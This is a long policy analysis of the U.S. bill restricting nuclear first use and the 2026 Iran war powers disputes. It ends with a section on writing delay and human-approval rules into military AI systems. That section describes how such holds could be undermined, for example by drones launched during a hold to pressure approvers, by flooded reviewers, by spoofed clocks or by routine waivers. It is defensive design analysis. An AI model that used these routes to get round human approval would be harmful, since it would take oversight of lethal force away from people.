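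Officials have reportedly improvised further checks. In 1974, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to consult him before acting on unusual orders from President Nixon, who was close to resigning. In January 2021, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, Mark Milley, reportedly reminded officers that the launch procedure included him. Neither man could legally have vetoed a presidential order.

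### What the bill would change

The main proposal before the U.S. Congress is the *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* (S. 192 in the Senate and H.R. 669 in the House). Its lead sponsors are Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, both Democrats. The bill opens with eight findings and a declaration of policy. Its binding part has two sentences, one prohibiting first-use strikes and one defining them.

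In the bill's findings, the sponsors argue that a nuclear first strike without a declaration of war would violate the Constitution, because it would be a major act of war and only Congress can declare war. A court would not have to accept that conclusion just because Congress had written it into a bill. The sponsors also state that officers must carry out a president's nuclear order in accordance with military law. Military law requires officers to obey only lawful orders, and the bill would make most first-use orders unlawful.

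The prohibition bars federal spending on a first-use strike unless the strike is "pursuant to a war declared by Congress that expressly authorizes such strike". An earlier version, which the advocacy group Council for a Livable World reprinted in *Senator Markey and Rep. Lieu Introduce the Restricting First Use* (2017), directly barred the president from using the armed forces for a first-use strike. The new wording relies on Congress's power over spending, which presidents find harder to dispute than a limit on how they command the military.

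Launching a missile costs almost nothing extra, since the government has already paid for the missile and its crew. The funding ban would therefore work mainly by making it clear to officers that the order was illegal. Another federal law makes it a crime for officials to knowingly spend money that Congress has not provided, which gives them a personal reason to hesitate.

The exception is narrow because it requires a declaration of war, and Congress last declared war in June 1942. Since then it has passed authorisations to use force, as it did before the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. An authorisation would not satisfy the bill, even if it mentioned nuclear weapons. This is odd, because the bill's findings quote the War Powers Resolution, a 1973 law on when presidents may send forces into combat, and the quoted passage accepts either a declaration or a specific authorisation.

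The words "such strike" could mean one named attack or any first use during the war. If Congress declared war and approved nuclear use in general, the president would again decide alone until the war ended.

### When "there has been a nuclear strike"

The bill defines an American nuclear attack as first use unless the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs have already confirmed to the president that "there has been a nuclear strike" against the United States, one of its territories or an ally. The bill does not specify when a strike has happened. If a missile in flight counts, the president could still launch on warning once both officials had confirmed the attack. If only a detonation counts, the bill would also ban launch on warning, because Congress could not vote before the missiles arrived.

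| Situation | If a strike begins at launch | If a strike requires a detonation |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors report missiles, but the officials have not confirmed an attack | Congress must vote | Congress must vote |
| The officials confirm missiles in flight toward the United States | The president may launch | Congress must vote |
| The officials confirm a nuclear explosion on US territory | The president may launch | The president may launch |

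The wording gives some support to both readings. "There has been a strike" normally describes something that has already hit. The test in the 2017 version was whether the president had determined that the enemy "has first launched" a nuclear strike, which clearly covered missiles in flight. A lawyer could argue that the sponsors dropped "launched" on purpose.

However, the bill must treat an American strike as beginning no later than launch, because a ban that took effect only when the warhead exploded would be useless. If "strike" means the same thing throughout the bill, an enemy strike also begins at launch. The sponsors may have rewritten the sentence to take the judgment away from the president, without meaning to change the timing.

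Markey's public explanation does not settle the question. In 2017 he said that no president should use nuclear weapons "except in response to a nuclear attack", but "attack" can mean either a launch or an explosion. On either reading, the president could retaliate after a confirmed explosion without authorisation from Congress. Council for Livable World's *Key National Security Legislation 2025-2026* is therefore too broad when it describes the bill as prohibiting any president from launching a nuclear strike without it first.

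Counting a launch as a strike would leave the danger of responding to a false alarm, because the two officials might confirm a mistaken warning. Requiring a detonation would remove that danger, but the country would lose some of its silo missiles in a real attack. Requiring a detonation is a defensible policy, but it would be a major change to the US nuclear posture, and members of Congress should know whether they are voting for it. The sponsors could make the choice clear by writing either "a nuclear weapon has exploded" or "an enemy has launched a nuclear weapon".

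The definition also does not require that the strike came from the country the United States then attacks. Under a literal reading, a North Korean nuclear attack on Japan would let the president strike Russia without a vote. The 2017 version avoided this problem by referring to a strike by "the enemy".

The definition also omits American forces abroad, although the War Powers passage in the findings includes them. If an enemy used a nuclear weapon against an aircraft carrier in the Pacific, it would be open to dispute whether that was a strike on the United States. The bill takes its list of allies from an arms export law that names NATO members, Japan, South Korea, Australia, New Zealand and Israel. That list omits the Philippines, which has had a defence treaty with the United States since 1951.

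The bill also does not name anyone to confirm a strike if the defence secretary or the chairman is dead or unreachable. In January 2024, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin was in hospital for three days before the White House found out. Other laws let deputies take over, but the bill should name them, because an attack on Washington could kill both officials and much of Congress.

### How fast Congress can vote

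Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941. President Roosevelt spoke to Congress at about 12:30 the next afternoon, and both houses voted for war within about an hour. Roosevelt signed the declaration at 4:10, about 27 hours after the first bombs fell.

Congress declared war on Japan in 1941 about as fast as it could, because members were near Washington, nobody doubted who had attacked, and only Jeannette Rankin voted no. Votes have usually taken longer when members disagreed. The 1941 vote also involved very little deliberation. Rankin tried to speak in the House, but the Speaker refused to recognise her.

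| Vote | Starting point | End point | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| War with Britain, 1812 | President Madison's message, 1 June | Madison signs, 18 June | 17 days |
| War with Japan, 1941 | Attack, 7 December | Roosevelt signs, 8 December | About 27 hours |
| Gulf War, 1991 | President Bush's request, 8 January | Both houses approve, 12 January | 4 days |
| Response to the September 11 attacks, 2001 | Attacks, 11 September | Both houses approve, 14 September | 3 days |
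| Attempt to stop the Iran war, 2026 | US attack, 28 February | Senate rejects it, 4 March | 4 days |

The last vote, which the Office of Senator Markey (2026) reported as 47 to 53, shows that the Senate can act within days even when deeply divided. A vote on nuclear first use might take about as long if members were already in Washington. During a recess, a majority of each house would first have to return.

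S. 192 includes no special procedure to speed up the vote. In the Senate, 41 of the 100 members can block most bills by refusing to end debate, a tactic called a filibuster. They could block a declaration of war the same way, even if most senators supported it. Under the bill, the strike cannot happen unless Congress acts. Supporters may welcome that outcome, but a minority of senators could cause it.

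### Whether the Constitution allows it

Opponents of such laws argue that Congress decides whether the country goes to war, and the president, as commander in chief, decides how to fight. They see the choice of a nuclear weapon over a conventional one as a military decision that Congress cannot control. Supporters reply that the Constitution also gives Congress power over military spending and over rules for the armed forces. Congress has used these powers to restrict methods of war, for example by banning the torture of prisoners. Supporters also regard a first nuclear strike as the start of a different war, even if fighting is already under way.

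The supporters' argument is strongest when the country is at peace, because a nuclear strike would start a war. It is weaker when an enemy is overrunning American troops. The framers of the Constitution deliberately left presidents the power to repel sudden attacks, and a president might see no other way to save those troops. S. 192 treats both situations alike. A narrower law could exempt strikes that defend forces already under attack, but it would then not cover the kind of war in which first use is perhaps most likely.

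Courts have usually declined to decide disputes between presidents and Congress over war, and a judge would be unlikely to rule before a launch. The administration's own lawyers would therefore have great influence. If they advised that the law was unconstitutional, a president could use their opinion to reassure hesitant officers.

### Allies who rely on the threat

The United States has promised to defend its allies, with nuclear weapons if necessary. During the Cold War, NATO feared that its conventional forces could not stop a Soviet invasion of West Germany, so it threatened to use nuclear weapons first. Some officials in South Korea, Japan and eastern Europe still value the option of first use. If a president needed approval from Congress to use nuclear weapons first, an enemy might bet that Congress would refuse, and an ally that feared a refusal might build its own bomb.

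The bill would preserve part of this protection, because the president would not need a vote in Congress to retaliate for a nuclear attack on a listed ally. But it would weaken the threat to answer a conventional, chemical or biological attack with nuclear weapons. That threat is already doubtful against a nuclear-armed enemy, since carrying it out would put American cities at risk.

Allied governments nevertheless take the threat seriously. President Obama considered ruling out first use in 2016 but dropped the idea after allies and some of his advisers objected. The Biden administration's 2022 review of nuclear policy also rejected a no-first-use pledge as too risky. Nobody can reliably measure how much such a rule would weaken deterrence.

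Congress could reassure an ally by approving nuclear use in advance for a particular case, such as an invasion of South Korea. Congress would have to amend S. 192 to permit this, because the bill requires a declared war. Advance approval would also return the final decision to the president, possibly years after the members who voted for it had left office.

### Secrecy and an enemy about to launch

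A public debate about a first strike would warn the target. Each house of Congress can meet in secret, as both did when they debated war with Britain in 1812, but today hundreds of members hurrying to Washington would attract attention, and a single leak would be enough to warn the target. The warning would do the most damage if the strike was meant to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons, because the enemy might hide its missiles or fire them.

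The bill is hardest to defend when an enemy seems about to launch. Suppose American intelligence agencies see North Korean crews preparing nuclear missiles and conclude that they will fire within hours. If the president waited a day for Congress, a city could be destroyed. But the bill restricts only nuclear weapons, so the president could still attack the missiles with conventional weapons and try to intercept any that were launched. W therefore includes only the harm that a nuclear strike would have prevented and these other defences would not.

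The earlier break-even formula shows how much this matters. Suppose a mistaken nuclear strike would cause a loss of 1,000, and the wait would expose half of all mistaken reports. If only a nuclear strike could stop the launch, W might be 500, and the president should wait unless the report is at least 50% likely to be right. If conventional weapons and interceptors could prevent four-fifths of that loss, W would fall to 100 and the threshold would rise to 83%. These numbers are invented, but any reduction in W would raise the threshold.

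Intelligence may not show with enough confidence that an enemy intends to attack, because crews also prepare missiles for exercises or to deter an attack they fear. A nuclear first strike would be even harder to justify against Russia, because its submarines at sea would survive and could retaliate. The argument for an exception to congressional approval is strongest against a country with a small arsenal in bunkers that conventional weapons cannot reach.

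### Other people who could consent

In 1984, Jeremy Stone, who led the Federation of American Scientists, proposed in the magazine *Foreign Policy* that the president get the consent of a committee of congressional leaders before any first use. The committee could meet by secure telephone and vote within an hour, which would answer much of the objection about secrecy and speed.

The main legal obstacle is *INS v. Chadha*, a 1983 decision in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that let one house of Congress overturn the executive's decisions in immigration cases. The court held that Congress can make law only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president. A committee veto over a nuclear strike would skip both steps. Defenders of such a veto can reply that the Constitution gives Congress the power to decide on war, so the committee would not be taking back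 a power that belongs to the president. No court has tested that argument on nuclear weapons.

Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman of Columbia University proposed a different check in *Foreign Affairs* in 2018. Before the military carried out a first-use order, the defence secretary would certify that it came from the president, and the attorney general would certify that it was legal. Their rule would not apply when the country was already under nuclear attack. Certification could take minutes, stay secret and leave policy to the president, but the president chooses both officials and can dismiss them.

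Dismissals take time, though, and tend to become public. In October 1973, Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned, his deputy also refused and left, and the third official in line carried out the order that evening. A certification rule might delay a determined president by only hours, but it would alert other people to the dispute.

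A no-first-use policy would rule out first use altogether. In 2019, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Adam Smith introduced a one-sentence bill that would have made it US policy not to use nuclear weapons first. A president could also adopt the policy by announcement, but a successor could withdraw it just as easily. Allies would probably object to it more strongly than to S. 192, which allows first use if Congress agrees.

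| Proposal | Who must agree | Likely time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 192 | Both houses of Congress | A day to several weeks | Hard to keep secret |
| Committee veto | A few congressional leaders | An hour or so | May be unconstitutional |
| Certification | Defence secretary and attorney general | Minutes to hours | The president can replace them |
| No first use | Nobody can approve a strike | None | Allies lose the threat entirely |

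Certification would help against a forged order, or one that a president gave in anger and might later regret. Only the committee and the full Congress could openly refuse a strike because it was unwise. A drafter could combine these ideas by requiring a vote of Congress except when intelligence shows that an enemy is about to launch, in which case certification would be enough. The officials would then have to certify both the evidence and the reason conventional weapons would not be enough. A president could abuse that exception, but only if two senior officials certified a false account.

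### Ten years without a vote

Congress considered the idea long before Markey and Lieu. In 1972, Senator J. William Fulbright tried to amend a war powers bill to ban first use without congressional approval, but the Senate rejected the amendment.

Markey and Lieu first introduced the bill in 2016, when Obama was president, and have reintroduced it in every Congress since. William Perry, a former defence secretary, supported it in 2017, saying he could not imagine a situation in which he would have recommended a nuclear first strike. The Council for a Livable World tracked a 2023 version, H.R. 669.

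Six Democrats and Bernie Sanders, an independent, sponsored the 2025 Senate bill when it was introduced. The Senate sent it to the Foreign Relations Committee, which has not voted on it. Senator Markey's office also published the same text as a proposed amendment to the annual defence bill for 2026, but the amendment did not become law.

Republican opposition explains only part of this record. In 2021 and 2022, Democrats held the presidency and both houses, and the bill still did not advance. Presidents of both parties have wanted to keep their authority over nuclear weapons, and many Democrats share the allies' concern about deterrence.

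### Nuclear threats in the Iran war

On 28 February 2026, President Trump ordered an attack on Iran without authorisation from Congress. According to the ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group, the targets included military sites, oil refineries and nuclear facilities. Iran is not known to have nuclear weapons, so an American nuclear strike on Iran would have been first use under either reading of S. 192.

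On 7 April, Trump threatened that "a whole civilization will die tonight" unless Iran gave in to his demands. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2026) called on Congress to intervene and reported that Vice President Vance had also hinted at nuclear use. But the Arms Control Association's *A Madman Without a Strategy* (2026) allowed that Trump might have meant a huge conventional bombing campaign, and condemned the threat either way. Human Rights Watch (2026) published a statement in which more than 200 organisations and experts called for an end to Trump's threats. Trump announced a ceasefire the same day he made the threat.

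When reporters asked Trump directly, he said he would not use nuclear weapons. On 23 April, he called the question "stupid" (Landers and Finnegan, *Trump says he won't use nuclear weapons in Iran*, 2026) and added that nobody should ever be allowed to use a nuclear weapon (Washington Examiner, *Trump rules out using nuclear weapons to end Iran war*, 2026). He ruled it out again around the start of September, after an exchange of strikes with Iran (Nicastro, *Iran War Day 186*, 2026). In October he said, "I wouldn't use nuclear. We don't have to" (quoted in Political Wire, *Trump Rules Out Nuclear Weapons, Ground Troops in Iran*, 2026).

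The debate continued after these denials. In May, *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* (Slovic and McDermott, 2026) argued that Trump had many of the psychological traits that might lead a president to use nuclear weapons unwisely. In August, former congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene claimed that the administration was planning a nuclear attack (Kirkwood, 2026, *MTG: Trump Officials Discussing Using Nuclear Weapons on Iran*), but no official has confirmed her claim.

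In late October, three anti-nuclear and physicians' groups circulated a statement to Congress. Back from the Brink's *Sign-on letter on Trump's threats to use nuclear weapons against Iran* (2026) describes "multiple, troubling threats" to use nuclear weapons after the November elections. More than 70 organisations had signed by 28 October, and more than 200 had two days later, according to Common Dreams' *200+ Global Groups Implore Congress to Prevent Trump Nuclear Attack on Iran* (2026). The article quotes a warning that even one nuclear weapon would "destroy a taboo that has held since Nagasaki".

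Senator Chris Murphy, who had been briefed on the war plans, warned at about the same time that carrying them out would destroy the country's commitment to the rule of law (Zhang, 2026, *Senator Briefed on Trump's Iran War Plans Warns of "Devastating Escalation"*). On 2 November, Common Dreams' *To Avoid 'Unconscionable Horror,' Trump Called to 'Unequivocally Rule Out' Nuclear Attack on Iran* (2026) reported that the conservative broadcaster Tucker Carlson thought Trump might consider a nuclear strike. People across the political spectrum then called on Trump to rule it out.

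The public evidence does not establish that Trump planned to use a nuclear weapon. But his denials were not binding, and he could have changed his mind the next day without asking anyone. The debate lasted about seven months, so Congress had plenty of time to vote on the question. Trump himself set the only urgent deadline, 7 April.

S. 192 would have made a nuclear strike on Iran unlawful, since Congress had not declared war. It would also have made a nuclear threat less convincing, because Iran would have known that Trump needed a vote in Congress that he would probably lose. People who think such threats can end wars will see this as a drawback.

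### What happened to the 60-day limit

The same war tested whether a president obeys a time limit that Congress has set. The War Powers Resolution requires a president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, and then to end their involvement within 60 days unless Congress has approved it. The law allows 30 more days if troops need them to withdraw safely, and makes an exception if an armed attack prevents Congress from meeting. For the Iran war, the 60 days ran out on 1 May.

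The administration argued that the limit no longer applied. On 30 April, Defense Secretary Hegseth told a Senate committee that the clock "pauses or stops in a ceasefire". The next day, Trump notified Congress that the hostilities "have terminated".

In June, 38 senators disputed this in a letter (Office of Senator Kelly, 2026). They pointed out that the navy was still blockading Iran with more than 20 warships and 200 aircraft, and that both sides had fired on each other since the ceasefire. Trump had said "we have a war right now" three days after telling Congress that hostilities had ended. The senators also cited the State Department's legal adviser, who had written in April that ceasefire talks do not by themselves end an armed conflict.

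The senators had the stronger argument. If a ceasefire could reset the 60-day clock, a president could fight for 59 days, pause, and start again. But the law gave the senators no quick way to enforce their interpretation.

Congress then tried another part of the law, which lets both houses order a withdrawal by concurrent resolution, which does not need the president's signature. The House had already passed one, and the Senate approved it on 23 June by 50 votes to 48 (DeCamp, 2026, *In Historic First, Congress Passes Concurrent War Powers Resolution*). Zengerle (2026), in *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*, reports that it was the first time both houses had given a president such an order since the law passed in 1973.

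ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026) reported that the White House said the vote had "no significance". The White House relied on the *Chadha* decision, since the president had not had a chance to sign or veto the resolution. In a July letter to Congress, Demand Progress (2026) and other groups replied that *Chadha* concerned powers that Congress had delegated and wanted to take back. They argued that Congress was taking nothing back in this case, because presidents have no power to wage an unauthorised war.

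On 7 July, two weeks after the Senate vote, Trump sent American forces back into combat, according to a letter to Congress from NIAC (2026), an Iranian American organisation. Later that month, the House narrowly passed another resolution to halt the war and the Senate rejected a similar one (Associated Press, 2026, *House again OKs resolution seeking to halt military action in Iran*). *How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One* (Finucane and Bridgeman, 2026) concluded that Trump had defied Congress and that it needed to act more firmly.

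Earlier presidents also found ways around the 60-day limit. Bill Clinton's air campaign over Kosovo in 1999 lasted 78 days, and his lawyers argued that Congress had approved it by funding it. In 2011, Obama's administration claimed that bombing Libya did not amount to "hostilities". Both administrations had to give a legal justification for continuing, but the limit did not stop either operation.

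S. 192 would be harder to evade than the 60-day limit in some ways. The limit applies after a war has begun, when a president has troops in the field and reasons to keep going, while S. 192 would require approval before the first nuclear weapon was launched or dropped. Lawyers can argue for months about whether a blockade counts as hostilities, but they would find it much harder to deny that the United States had used a nuclear weapon. S. 192 would also avoid the *Chadha* problem, because it would be an ordinary law sent to the president for signature.

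The law's weakness is that it also depends on people in the executive branch to obey it. Officials could stretch the meaning of "strike" or "confirming", or declare the law unconstitutional, and Congress could not undo a nuclear attack afterward. Changing the launch procedure would make the law harder to disobey. For example, crews might need a code held by a second official to authenticate a first-use order. Designers would then have to make sure that this requirement could not block retaliation if an attack killed that official.

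### The next Congress

The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bills it has not passed, including S. 192 and H.R. 669, will expire then. Supporters will have to introduce new versions and find sponsors again, which gives them a chance to correct the definition before a vote.

Democrats will control both houses, so they can hold hearings and schedule votes. But *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War* (Anderson, 2026) notes that they will not have enough votes on their own to overcome a filibuster or a presidential veto. Anderson expects them to need legislation that gives them leverage over Trump's willingness to veto bills, and probably some Republican votes. He is writing about limits on the Iran war, but a first-use bill would face the same obstacles.

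Congress could put the restriction in the annual defence bill, because a president who vetoes that bill also delays money and authority that the military wants. Even if Trump signed it, he could issue a statement calling the restriction unconstitutional, as presidents of both parties have done with other limits on their military powers.

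## Writing the delay into the rules an AI system follows

S. 192 leaves open whether a missile in flight counts as a strike. Lawyers could argue about that for weeks, but an AI system has to apply its rules within milliseconds, so whoever drafts a delay rule has to settle such questions beforehand. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) similarly argues that human authority over nuclear launches means little until states turn the principle into operational safeguards.

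### What triggers the delay

A rule can list the actions that trigger the delay, such as firing at a target on another state's territory or shutting down a foreign power plant. Software can check a list quickly, crews can rehearse it, and an auditor can tell whether anyone broke the rule. But a list covers only what its writers thought of, so one that names missiles and aircraft may miss an armed boat.

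The alternative is a general standard, such as applying the delay to any action that is irreversible and aimed at people or foreign territory. This would cover weapons that nobody has built yet, but it has gaps. Jamming a rival's early-warning satellites is reversible, hurts nobody directly and happens in space, so it would not trigger the delay, even though the rival might take it for the start of a nuclear attack. Switching off a foreign hospital's network for an hour is also reversible, although patients could die.

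A better standard would cover any action that could kill someone or that affects another state's territory, forces, networks or satellites. Kimball (2026) warns in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that autonomous weapons could attack sites linked to nuclear forces and provoke nuclear retaliation. The rule should therefore require a delay before any attack on such a site, even one using conventional weapons.

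If a rule delays only actions that meet a standard, someone has to judge whether each action meets it. The White House's *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*, a directive Obama signed in 2012, required the president's approval for any cyber operation "reasonably likely" to have "significant consequences". These included loss of life, serious retaliation against the United States, and serious harm to property, foreign policy or the economy. However, the head of the department that wanted to carry out the operation decided whether it met the test. A department keen to act may well underestimate the risk of retaliation. If an AI system makes this judgment instead, a mistake about the target can also cause it to skip the delay that would have exposed the mistake.

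Some standards are too vague for software to apply. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the Senate's defence bill leaves "appropriate levels of human judgment" undefined. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which summarises a discussion among more than 60 specialists, recommends specifying the function, the system and the human role. A rule such as "AI must not escalate" might then become "the targeting software on a destroyer may not send a firing order against anything on land until the captain and a named official ashore have approved that target".

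A drafter can combine the two approaches by listing the actions that always trigger the delay and using a standard for everything else. The trigger should also count everything the system has done to the same state in the past day, because a system allowed to disrupt one foreign server without waiting could otherwise disrupt 500 in an afternoon.

### Exceptions and advance authorisation

A standard that covers another state's forces would, if read literally, also delay fire against an incoming missile, so the rule needs exceptions. A list of exceptions is clear, but Michael objected to Anthropic's list on the grounds that nobody can foresee 20 years of military uses, and that objection applies to any list. If the list omits a necessary exception, a ship could be lost. A general exception for "defensive" actions would be too broad, because a government can describe almost any attack as defensive.

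The exception should instead depend on facts that sensors or crews can check. It could apply when an uncrewed weapon in flight is heading for something the system protects and the response would destroy only that weapon. The military could keep a list of systems that have passed tests against this standard and add new ones without rewriting the rule.

Such an exception is a form of advance authorisation, in which people approve a class of responses beforehand and the system acts without asking again. Advance authorisation works when there are only seconds to respond, and it gives lawyers and engineers time to examine the plan calmly. Its main weakness is that circumstances may change after the plan is approved. People who approve a response at the time can see the actual target, which matters if it might be an airliner.

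This matters less when the authorisation is narrower. Obama's cyber directive let the president approve in advance the criteria for responding to persistent malicious activity. Agencies could use these responses only if network defence and law enforcement were not enough, and only with the minimum action needed. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, usefully defines a "specific target group" to include a particular flight of enemy aircraft but not a model of aircraft. A delay rule could allow advance approval of a whole class of targets when they are weapons in flight, but require approval of the particular group when the targets may have people inside.

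President Eisenhower went much further in the 1950s, when he gave some commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from him. This made killing the president less useful to an enemy, but it also meant more people could start a nuclear war.

An advance authorisation should state the area, the type of target, the permitted response and an end date. It might lapse after 30 days or when the ship leaves the area. A cap on automatic actions also helps in cyber defence, where software might need a person's approval to continue after isolating 50 machines. For interceptors, reaching the cap should alert a senior officer without stopping the guns, because the ship needs them most in a large attack.

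Systems also tend to acquire new uses. The Federation of American Scientists lists "firebreaks" among its policy options. These would prevent a tool approved for a supporting task from being used for a riskier one without new review, testing and authorisation. For example, software approved to sort satellite images should need new approval before an update lets it rank targets.

### When the clock starts and how long it runs

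Suppose a cyber unit has to wait 30 minutes before attacking a foreign network, and the clock starts when the software recommends the attack. If the message takes 12 minutes to reach the duty officer and the officer takes another 8 to get to a secure terminal, the officer has only 10 minutes to think. If the clock instead starts when the officer opens the file, the officer gets the full 30 minutes but can block the attack indefinitely by never opening it.

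Two clocks would solve this. The first starts when the evidence appears on the approver's screen and guarantees a minimum time to examine it. The second starts when the system detects the threat and runs until the last useful moment to act. If the second clock runs out before the first, the default applies.

The rule should also state what pauses or restarts the clock, to avoid a dispute like the one over the 60-day War Powers limit. A change of target should restart it, because the approver has to assess the new target. Routine sensor updates should not restart it, or a radar that reports every few seconds would keep the action on hold forever.

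A device separate from the AI system should time the delay, so that a fault in the system cannot end it early. It should count the seconds itself, because many computers set their clocks by satellite signals that an enemy can fake.

The delay can last a fixed time or until an event occurs. A fixed time, like ARI's five-second minimum, is easy to test and leaves little to argue about during an emergency. Waiting for an event, such as radar confirmation, ties the delay to the evidence, but the event may never occur if the radar has failed. A drafter can combine the two by writing "until radar confirms or rules out the launch, but no longer than ten minutes".

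### Whom the system tells and what it may do while it waits

The system should simultaneously notify the person who can approve the action and the deputy who may have to take over. If the action affects another state, it should also notify someone outside the military who understands how that state is likely to react. Notifying more people makes it more likely that someone will spot a mistake, but also that the news will leak, and each recipient may assume that another is checking. The notice should therefore name the person whose answer counts.

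Obama's cyber directive is a good checklist for the notice. It required officials to make all reasonable efforts to identify the adversary, establish who owned the targets and where they were, and identify the people an operation could affect. The notice could report what the system found on each point and what it could not establish. It should also show how much time is left and what will happen if nobody answers. Amoroso and colleagues say approvers must be able to check how the machine interpreted the evidence as well as what it recommends, so the notice should link to the original sensor data.

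During the hold, the system can gather evidence, raise readiness and take reversible protective steps, within limits. Reading more sensor data is harmless, but flying a drone across a border for a better look may provoke the clash that the delay is meant to prevent. Crews can load interceptors out of sight, but moving missile launchers out of their garrison will show up on a rival's satellite images, so a person should approve it first. Protective steps include sending people to shelters, moving a ship and isolating a network.

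The system must not do anything that makes it harder for the approver to refuse a request. Suppose it launches one-way attack drones during a one-hour hold, so that they reach the border just as the hold ends. By the time the approver looks at the request, the drones are low on fuel and will crash unless they strike. The approver would then be under pressure to agree because of a launch that nobody approved.

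### What happens if nobody answers

If the approver is asleep, dead, cut off or unable to decide, the system follows its default rule. An enemy who knows that rule can plan around it.

If the default is to proceed, a request goes ahead when the reviewer doesn't respond. Suppose a system sends 200 requests a year, the reviewer misses one in ten, and 5% of the requests are mistaken. On average, 20 actions a year will go ahead without review, and one of them will be a mistake. One such mistake a year is acceptable if the action is disconnecting a laptop, but not if it is bombing a neighbouring country. Officials who want a strike would also have a reason to send the request when the reviewer is likely to be asleep.

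Proceeding suits actions that are easy to undo or very harmful to postpone. It can also suit an action that a person has already ordered. Under Winnefeld's recallable order, the president has already given the order, and silence means only that nobody has cancelled it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* cites a US policy statement that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out the president's nuclear decisions. A recallable order is consistent with that principle if launch crews still have to act when the order takes effect, but not if a computer fires the missiles when a timer reaches zero.

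If the default is to drop the action, an enemy can prevent a response by killing the decision-maker or cutting communications. This is a serious problem when the state will get no second chance to respond, but much less of one when it can make the same request the next day. Dropping therefore suits nuclear first use and most offensive cyber operations. Officials should be able to resubmit a lapsed request, but only with new evidence or after circumstances have changed, so that they can't wear down an approver by resending it every hour.

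If the action stays on hold, someone has to be available to decide, or the hold becomes a refusal. The rule needs a line of successors and a time limit for each. If each of three officials can be reached 90% of the time, and the causes of their absences are unrelated, all three will be out of reach only once in 1,000 cases. But one bomb could kill all three if they work in the same building, so they should work in different places and use different communication links. They also need to know when authority has passed to them, since two people who both believe they are in charge may give opposite orders.

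A request on hold also goes out of date. A mobile missile launcher can drive tens of kilometres in an hour, so an approval based on an old image might send a missile into a village. The system should cancel the request once it loses track of the target. Holding a request makes sense for actions that stay useful for hours and that a state would not want to abandon because one official is unreachable.

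| Default | How an enemy or an insider could exploit it | Actions it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | Flood or distract the reviewers | Isolating a machine, intercepting a missile, carrying out an order a leader has already given |
| Drop | Kill or cut off the decision-maker | Nuclear first use, offensive cyber operations |
| Hold | Attack the whole line of successors, or wait for the evidence to go out of date | Striking a launcher that may fire again |

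The system can sometimes fall back on a milder action, such as continuing to block traffic from a foreign server if nobody approves disabling it. A drafter should look for such a fallback first, because it reduces the harm that any of the three defaults can cause.

Whatever the default, the system should not treat lost contact as proof of an attack. A storm can also cut a cable, and an enemy might cut one on purpose to trigger the action.

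### Who may waive the delay

Directive 3000.09 lets any of four senior officials ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive its review of new weapons in cases of "urgent military need". It does not define that phrase or limit how long a waiver lasts.

Trump's June 2026 memorandum has a tighter clause on a different subject, government contracts. It requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against White House AI policies, but allows exceptions of up to one year. The agency head must report each exception in writing to two of the president's advisers within 30 days, and cannot delegate that task.

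A waiver of a military delay should last hours or days, since it responds to a particular emergency. The official who grants it should outrank the person who wants to act, and should record the reason. If there is no time to reach such an official, the commander on the spot could waive the delay and report it within a day. In most cases the waiver should remove only the waiting time and still require the second person's consent, which may take just seconds.

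### Who should write the rule

The armed forces know how much time each weapon allows, information that is often secret, and can revise a rule within weeks. But the executive can abolish its own rule just as quickly. In 2018 Trump rescinded Obama's cyber directive, which had set up an approval process that CyberScoop's *PPD-20 elimination opens arguments over how U.S. should conduct offensive hacking operations* calls "intricate". In June 2026 Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to question whether the Pentagon had properly analysed the risks of rewriting Directive 3000.09 in 90 days.

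A law lasts longer because a president cannot repeal it alone, and the public can see who voted for it. But legislators are slow and often settle for phrases such as "appropriate levels of human judgment" because they cannot agree on more precise wording.

The AI system's developer knows best how the system behaves and could make the hold very hard to bypass. But voters did not choose the developer, and it may not have access to classified information about the threat. It also has little power over the US government. *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI* (Barbee-Garrett, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) interprets Trump's memorandum as ordering an end to contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

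No single group has all the knowledge needed to write these rules. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists discussion said that policymakers often understand AI models too poorly to write precise rules, while developers know too little about nuclear operations to predict how their systems would behave in a crisis.

The legislature should probably decide which actions need a delay, whose consent they require, and what the default is for the most serious ones. The military can then set the exact delay times and name the approvers, in a classified annex if necessary. The developer should test whether its system waits as required and report where it is unreliable. The developer may also refuse to sell a system for a use it considers unsafe, but should do so before the military depends on the system.

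### How the rule can fail

A delay rule can remain in force on paper long after people have stopped following it, for example if waivers become routine. After the Pentagon revised Directive 3000.09 in 2023, Breaking Defense tried to work out why apparently no weapon had needed to go through the senior review. Either none had met the criteria, or every weapon that did had received a waiver.

A later law makes such waivers easier to count. According to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws, the defense secretary must notify Congress of each waiver within 30 days and give the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. But the count is hard to interpret without knowing how many weapons needed review. Ten waivers would be alarming out of 12 weapons but unremarkable out of 400. A delay rule should require the military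 to report the number of waivers and the number of actions the rule covered. If the share of actions waived keeps rising, the delay may be too long in practice, or commanders may have stopped taking it seriously.

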